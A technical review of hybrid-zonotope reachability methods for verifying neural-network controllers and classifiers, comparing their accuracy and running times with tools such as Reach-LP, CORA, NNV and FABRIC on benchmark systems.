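For a nonlinear plant x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), the October 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues encloses the set of triples (x, u, f(x, u)) in a hybrid zonotope called an envelope. A backward step then keeps each state x for which there are an input u and a next state y such that (x, u) is in the network's graph set, (x, u, y) is in the envelope, and y is in the target. The resulting set contains every state that reaches the target in one step, but it may also contain states that do not.

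The SOS ("special ordered sets") method and OVERT, an existing tool, both build envelopes by first breaking f into functions of one variable. SOS joins points on the curve with straight lines and adds an error band of constant width. OVERT uses separate piecewise linear upper and lower bounds, so the gap between them can vary. With ten breakpoints, SOS needs 22 continuous factors, 9 binary factors and 14 constraints, while OVERT needs 36, 9 and 20. OVERT usually gives the tighter envelope.

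The test system is a Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear model, whose second state follows

x₂(t+1) = 0.3x₁(t) + 0.82x₂(t) − 0.3x₁(t)³ + 0.3u(t)

A ReLU network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons controls the system. The domain for x₁ is [−2, 1.1], and the target is a square with sides of 0.1. If the ten breakpoints are evenly spaced, the piecewise-linear approximation of x₁³ is off by up to 0.16. Multiplied by 0.3, this becomes an error of about 0.05 in x₂, or half the width of the target, so the first backward sets are loose.

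A refinement step reduces the error from the straight-line approximation. The algorithm computes a rough backward set, uses MILPs to find a box around it, and rebuilds the envelope over that smaller box with the same number of breakpoints. Halving the box's width roughly quarters the error without changing the number of factors or constraints. In the five-step example, one round of refinement gave nearly all the improvement, and further rounds mainly added computing time. The true sets used for comparison were estimated from a grid of simulated starting states, so the comparison illustrates the method's accuracy, while the soundness guarantee comes from the proof.

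The method also handles other activation functions. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, consists of two line segments, so it has an exact description of the same size as ReLU's. Smooth functions such as tanh and sigmoid need envelopes. Another experiment used a trained tanh controller with two layers of 5 neurons and OVERT envelopes with seven breakpoints. By the paper's formulas, each neuron then needs 24 continuous factors, 6 binary factors and 14 constraints before it is connected to the rest of the network. The ten neurons add 60 binary factors, compared with 10 for a ReLU network of the same size. The computed sets contained all the sampled states. Refinement again stopped helping after one round, perhaps because it rebuilds only the plant's envelope, not the network's.

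### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks apply small filters across an image. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* analyzes them as image classifiers, without a plant. A convolutional layer is a linear map followed by an activation function, so flattening the image into a long vector turns it into an ordinary layer with a large weight matrix made up mostly of zeros. Average pooling is also linear. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, is piecewise linear and so has an exact hybrid-zonotope description.

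The resulting networks are too large for the 2024 method, which solves MILPs at every layer. The new version gets its neuron bounds from CROWN, a fast algorithm that encloses a network between linear functions and can run on a graphics processor. It also has a simpler rule for removing neurons. The method multiplies the width of each neuron's output range by the sum of its absolute outgoing weights, and replaces the neuron with an interval if the product is at most a chosen limit ρ. Removing m neurons from a layer therefore adds at most ρm to the total width of the intervals in the next layer. With ρ = 0 and γ = 0, the method is exact again.

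The main test used two networks and 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, and the simulated attack let every pixel at or above a brightness threshold take any value from 0 to a low limit. The baseline was α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimises its linear bounds.

| Network | Threshold | New upper limit | Verified, hybrid zonotope | Verified, α-CROWN | Time, hybrid zonotope | Time, α-CROWN |
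|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 245 | 2.55 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.514 s | 0.259 s |
| Small | 230 | 3.825 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.706 s | 0.343 s |
| Small | 200 | 12.75 | 69.2% | 67.9% | 1.751 s | 0.592 s |
| Large | 245 | 2.55 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0.809 s | 0.319 s |
| Large | 230 | 3.825 | 80.5% | 80.4% | 1.420 s | 0.412 s |
| Large | 200 | 12.75 | 68.8% | 66.7% | 3.604 s | 0.655 s |

The extra accuracy matters only for the strongest attack. On the large network, the more accurate method verified 21 more images out of 1,000 and took 5.5 times as long. An unverified image is not necessarily vulnerable.

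A second test used a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The six layers that the paper lists have 62,464 neurons in total. The removal rule left 3,295 of them when each pixel could vary by 0.001, and 3,812 when it could vary by 0.01. The paper describes this as a 90% reduction in each layer, but at 0.01 the last of the six layers kept 269 of its 512 neurons. Reduction and set computation took 3.19 seconds on average. The paper gives no verification rate for this network, so it is unclear whether the sets were tight enough to prove anything useful.

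### Recurrent networks

Zhang and Xu (2026) join two recurrent networks, one acting as the controller and the other modeling the plant, into a single closed-loop network. Each layer receives its own hidden state from the previous step and the current output of the layer below. Both inputs depend on the same starting state, so treating them as independent would bring back the pairing problem.

An operation called the constrained product avoids this by stacking the two sets of coordinates and keeping a single copy of the shared factors, so both coordinates always come from the same starting state. The algorithm built one of the sets later in the same chain, so that set already contains all the factors and constraints of the other. The operation therefore adds no factors. New factors come only from unstable neurons, each of which adds as many as it would in a feedforward network.

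To limit the cost, the user chooses the maximum number of binary factors N_b that the neurons may add. CROWN first bounds the input of every neuron at every time step. The algorithm then ranks all unstable neurons by

score = −αβ/2

which is the area of the triangle that would replace the neuron's exact graph. The N_b neurons with the largest areas keep their binary factors, and the rest become triangles. Because the ranking covers all layers and time steps at once, the user controls the total directly, which the ratio test in the 2024 method does not allow. Zhang and Xu prove that raising N_b never makes the set larger, and that the result is exact once N_b reaches the number of unstable neurons. They avoid relaxing every neuron because, they write, this tends to make the sets overly conservative.

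The score is a heuristic that does not account for how strongly a neuron affects the final state, so a neuron with a large triangle but tiny outgoing weights can use up a binary factor that would be more useful for another neuron. According to the paper, other ranking rules would fit into the same algorithm.

The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. A network with 4 memory units models the carts, and one with 8 units models the controller. From a small box of starting states, the number of unstable neurons rises from 3 at step 2 to 9 at step 5. Nine binary factors are therefore enough for exact sets, with at most 512 combinations to consider. A limit of two factors gives larger sets with at most four combinations. This shows that the trade-off works, but a modern solver can easily handle a problem with nine binary factors.

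The analysis also computes the starting states that reach an unsafe region at step 5 and uses them to build a set of unsafe sequences. In the example, this set is a Cartesian product of the reachable sets at each step, so it also includes sequences that combine states from different trajectories. Finding an actual unsafe trajectory requires picking a single starting state and running it through the network.

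Here "exact" refers to the two trained networks. The first network only approximates the model that the carts follow, and the paper does not bound the approximation error.

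## How does the method compare with other verifiers?

The Wisconsin group has tested its exact method on linear plants with two or four state variables and on a network that imitates a pendulum. In these tests, the method was faster than the other exact methods and more accurate than the approximate ones. However, the problems were small, and the group ran all the comparisons itself.

### Forward analysis

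Zhang and Xu tested the neuron-splitting algorithm from their October 2022 paper on the double integrator with a three-layer ReLU controller. The initial set was two separate squares, with positions in [2.05, 2.45] or [2.55, 2.95] and velocities in [−0.2, 0.2]. One binary factor is enough to describe both squares. The calculation covered two time steps and ran on a computer with a 3.7 GHz processor and 32 GB of memory.

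| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotopes | 0.146 s | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes (Reach-CZ) | 0.312 s | 0 |
| Reach-LP | 0.032 s | 3.34 |
| Reach-LP with partitioning | 2.297 s | 0.23 |
| Reach-SDP | 108.77 s | 0.79 |
| Reach-SDP with partitioning | 5,222.91 s | 0.33 |

The error is the excess size of the final set divided by the size of the exact set, so the Reach-LP set is 4.34 times as large as the exact one.

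Reach-CZ is the group's earlier method, which keeps a list of convex pieces. Reach-LP encloses the network between linear functions and uses linear programs to bound the next states. Reach-SDP describes the ReLU functions with quadratic inequalities and solves a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices that usually takes much longer to solve than a linear program. The partitioned versions split the initial set into smaller cells and analyse each separately, which tightens the bounds because fewer neurons are unstable over a small cell.

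Reach-LP was more than four times as fast as the exact method, so it is the better choice when the unsafe region is far away. The exact method is better when the user needs accuracy, because Reach-LP with partitioning took 16 times as long and its set was still 23% too large.

Zhang and Xu attribute the gain over Reach-CZ to storing each reachable set as one hybrid zonotope instead of several constrained zonotopes. Reach-CZ also accepts only a single convex initial set, so it would have to treat the two squares separately. That separate treatment can't be the whole explanation, because the hybrid zonotopes had a similar lead in the group's next test, which started from a single box.

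The double-integrator test also included a star-shaped unsafe region. A star is not convex, but one hybrid zonotope can describe it, so the safety check needs one MILP per time step, while the constrained-zonotope method needs several linear programs. Gurobi solved the MILPs in 0.016 seconds, and MOSEK solved the linear programs in 0.063 seconds. Because the solvers differ, the set format may not explain the whole gap.

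The next test used a four-state model of lateral motion with a two-layer controller, and covered one time step. The exact method took 0.062 seconds and Reach-CZ took 0.110. The relaxed hybrid-zonotope method took longer than the exact one, at 0.079 seconds, because it computes the exact set first and then simplifies it. Its set was 8% too large. Any time saved would come later, when a solver has fewer binary variables to handle, and a one-step test ends before then. The approximate version of Reach-CZ, which simplifies each neuron along the way, took 0.047 seconds and gave a set that was 20% too large.

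### Backward analysis

In their March 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues compared the graph-set method with Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), another exact method. RPM starts in one linear region of a network and crosses from region to region until it has listed them all. It analyzes a network alone, not a plant with a neural controller, so the test used a network that had learned the motion of a damped pendulum. The network had one hidden layer of 12 neurons and mapped the current angle and angular velocity to the next ones.

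The hybrid-zonotope method computed 50 backward sets in 0.891 seconds in MATLAB, on a desktop with an Intel Core i9-12900K processor and 16 GB of memory. RPM computed the same sets in 69.844 seconds in Julia. This 78-fold difference is hard to interpret because RPM returns a list of polytopes, whereas the hybrid-zonotope method returns matrices that describe the polytopes implicitly. After 50 steps, those matrices have 600 binary factors, so checking whether the set overlaps an initial set would mean solving a MILP with 600 binary variables. The paper doesn't report how long that would take.

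The five-step safety proof for the double integrator includes the final check. The initial set had positions in [−1.25, 0.25] and velocities in [0.4, 0.6]. Building the five sets took 0.007 seconds and solving the MILPs took 0.560 seconds, about 99% of the total.

The paper compares the method with BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP. BReach-LP first finds a box of states from which some permitted control input could drive the system to the target. It then replaces the network with linear bounds over that box and shrinks the box with linear programs. ReBReach-LP adds a refinement step. Both produced boxes that overlapped the initial set and so raised a false alarm. The exact method settled the safety question that these approximate methods could not, which is the clearest practical benefit in the group's tests. The paper doesn't report running times for BReach-LP or ReBReach-LP.

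### A network with 100 neurons

The largest controller in these tests, from the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, has 100 ReLU neurons. It controls a ground robot with four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The calculation covered five forward steps on the same type of processor, with 32 GB of memory.

The exact calculation took 47.36 seconds. Repeating it with the neuron-removal step described earlier took longer, even though the reduced networks were small. With the tolerance set to 4% of the largest neuron range in each layer, the networks had 3 to 13 neurons and the calculation took 62.78 seconds. At 6%, they had 1 to 11 neurons and it took 70.15 seconds.

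The paper doesn't explain the slowdown. One likely reason is that the algorithm must solve two MILPs per original neuron to find its range before determining which neurons to remove. For 100 neurons and five steps, that is about 1,000 MILPs, with or without the reduction. The smaller sets should make later safety checks faster, but the example doesn't include one, so it doesn't show whether the reduction saves time overall.

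The group also plotted its sets against those from Reach-LP and from NNV, a verification tool that uses star sets. A star set is like a constrained zonotope, but its factors obey linear inequalities. The sets from NNV and Reach-LP became looser with each step, while the hybrid-zonotope sets did not. In a two-step backward test, the hybrid-zonotope sets were also tighter than those from BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP at the second step. The paper gives no running times for these other methods, so the comparison supports claims about accuracy but not speed.

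### Does the method scale?

These problems have few state variables, which makes them easier than you would expect from the number of neurons. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns, but with two state variables, at most 5,051 of them can occur. The limit rises to about 4.1 million with four state variables and 19 trillion with ten. A solver that handles 100 neurons with four state variables may therefore fail with ten.

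Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. A network with ℓ layers, n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and the simplest exact verifier checks them one by one. Froese and colleagues show that this is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, a standard assumption that certain logic problems have no algorithm faster than exponential. A better set format can therefore help on typical problems but cannot remove the worst case. Trained controllers may be much easier than the worst case, so only larger tests can settle how well the method scales in practice.

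Network depth also affects solve time. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, timed emptiness checks on three networks with two inputs and 240 neurons each. Gurobi took 0.317 seconds for the network with one hidden layer, 0.423 for two layers and 1.396 for three. Each MILP had 240 binary variables, so the number of binary factors alone does not predict the difficulty. These times, from a separate group at Georgia Tech, are encouraging, but each comes from a single check on a network without a feedback loop.

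A feedback loop adds depth with every time step, because the output of one pass through the network affects the input of the next. The group's tests with controllers covered only one to five steps. The hardness theorem doesn't apply directly to longer horizons, because a loop repeats the same weights and the theorem allows different weights in each layer. But each step still adds a full set of binary variables to the final MILP.

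Set construction speed is therefore a poor measure of the method's total computing time, because the graph-set method postpones most of the work until someone plots or analyzes the sets. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example from a pendulum with a 20-neuron controller. Each new reachable set took about 5 milliseconds to compute, but plotting the sets for 15 steps took 7,378 seconds, about two hours. Finding only the minimum and maximum of each state variable took 34 seconds.

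The comparisons with other verifiers have further weaknesses. Some of the programs were written in different languages, which can change running times considerably. The group used default settings for BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP, which an expert might have tuned to get tighter sets. Many of the running times are also fractions of a second, so fixed overheads can affect them as much as the algorithm does.

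### Nonlinear plants

All four inventors of the hybrid zonotope co-wrote the functional-decomposition paper. Like the envelope method that the Wisconsin group published later in 2023, the paper's method breaks the plant's equations into simpler functions and encloses each one in a hybrid zonotope. These functions have one or two variables, such as sin(x₁) or the product of x₂ and cos(x₁). Adding the exact graph of the ReLU controller gives a set of pairs, each containing a state and a possible next state. The method builds this set once and reuses it at every time step.

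Siefert and colleagues compared their method with four established tools on a pendulum benchmark, which they changed to require computing reachable sets rather than proving safety. The controller had two hidden layers of 25 neurons, and the calculation covered 20 steps of 0.05 seconds. From a small initial set, CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR each finished in under a second. The hybrid-zonotope method took 312 seconds and NNV took 2,086.

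With a larger initial set, however, only the hybrid-zonotope method produced usable sets for the full second, and it took 2,377 seconds. The errors of CORA, JuliaReach and NNV grew out of control, and POLAR stopped after seven steps. Siefert and colleagues found no settings that fixed these failures, but NNV succeeded after they split the initial set into 160 parts. If the same split worked for CORA, at under a second per part, CORA would need less than three minutes. The result shows that hybrid zonotopes can handle a large initial set without splitting it, but not that they are the fastest way to handle one.

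More than 96% of the running time went to replacing the reachable set with a simpler convex one every three steps, which stops the sets from growing more and more complex. Apart from a one-off simplification of the set of pairs, everything else took 8 seconds. A faster way to simplify hybrid zonotopes would therefore help more than a faster way to build them.

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the factors can be multiplied together. These sets can have curved boundaries, which suits nonlinear plants, and many operations on them take only polynomial time. CORA encloses each layer's outputs rather than representing them exactly, so it can flag a safe system as possibly unsafe.

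Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, split the horizon between forward and backward analysis so that each covers fewer steps. To show that a system avoids an unsafe region, their method computes forward sets from the initial states for most of the horizon and backward sets from the unsafe region for the last few steps. The system is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe region and the last forward set touches no backward set. To show that the system reaches a goal, the backward set must contain only states certain to reach the goal, and the last forward set must lie inside it.

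Akinwande and colleagues tested this on three nonlinear benchmarks and compared it with forward analysis alone:

| Benchmark | Forward steps + backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, reach goal | FABRIC, avoid unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight) | 15 + 5 | 2–3 s | 10–17 s | 6–9 s |
| Unicycle (simple car) | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 261–385 s | 260–409 s |
| Attitude (aircraft orientation) | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 7,350–10,659 s | 3,459–4,182 s |

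Across three controller sizes on the Unicycle benchmark, FABRIC was up to seven times as fast for each property. But a single forward run proves both properties, so a fair comparison adds the two FABRIC times. FABRIC is then two to four times as fast. On TORA, the backward analysis took more time than it saved, and on Attitude only the avoidance proof became faster.

Akinwande and colleagues did not compare FABRIC with the Wisconsin group's method, but their tests are much larger. The Unicycle controllers have up to 1,000 neurons, compared with 500 in the original benchmark, and the horizon is 50 steps. FABRIC can handle problems of this size because it encloses intermediate sets in boxes, which removes most of their complexity but loses some accuracy.

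Running forward analysis for some steps and backward analysis for the rest would not bring the same saving to exact hybrid zonotopes. Each forward step would add a copy of the network's binary factors to the forward set, and each backward step would add one to the backward set, so intersecting the two sets would give a MILP with as many binary variables as forward or backward analysis alone.

### Independent tests

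ARCH-COMP, an annual competition with a category for systems under neural-network control, is the natural place for a neutral comparison. Its organisers run the tools on the same hardware and publish the code, but hybrid zonotopes have not featured in the last two editions. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. The same tools except NNV took part the next year (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). There seems to be no independent test elsewhere that compares the Wisconsin group's method with current tools.

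The competition focuses on continuous-time plants, most of them nonlinear, whereas the exact method needs a linear plant in discrete time, so its absence from the competition does not mean that it would do badly. The current entrants rely on fast approximations. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the plant, and splits the initial set when the result is too loose.

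One of the 12 benchmarks, VerticalCAS, would suit hybrid zonotopes better. It is an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which nine ReLU networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, advise the pilot to climb or descend. Each network scores the possible advisories, and the previous advisory determines which network is used next. Binary factors can represent this switching directly. Siefert and colleagues applied their method to a version with a linear discrete-time plant, and argue that other tools need simplifying assumptions to handle its mixture of networks and logic.

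### Using the safety check to train a network

A verifier normally accepts or rejects a finished network, but Chung and Kousik use the emptiness test to repair one. They replace the limits [−1, 1] on some of the initial set's factors with [−r, r] and find the smallest r for which the reachable set touches the unsafe region. If r is below 1, the initial set would have to shrink for the network to be safe. If r is above 1, the network is safe with some margin. They therefore train the network to increase r.

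The exact value of r comes from a MILP, which gives little information about how a small change in the weights would affect r. Chung and Kousik compute the training signal from a convex relaxation instead, and run the exact test every five iterations. Training stops only when the exact test succeeds, so the relaxation cannot cause a false proof.

The new method took 48 seconds to repair a network with 240 neurons in one layer. The group's earlier method, based on constrained zonotopes, took 1,598 seconds for 20 neurons and timed out at 30. Almost all of the 48 seconds was spent on calculating the training signal rather than on the exact check.

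Chung and Kousik also trained a three-neuron controller for a double integrator in 12.6 seconds, so that from every state in a chosen non-convex region, the next state is also in that region. By induction, the modelled system stays in the region at every future time step. But the training is sensitive to its settings, and if it fails, the user cannot tell whether a safe controller exists.

Hybrid zonotopes can also be used to check more complicated requirements. The toolbox *pyspect* (2025) breaks requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "avoid this area until you have reached that one", into a series of reachability problems. It can solve these problems with hybrid zonotopes for discrete-time systems, with or without a neural network.
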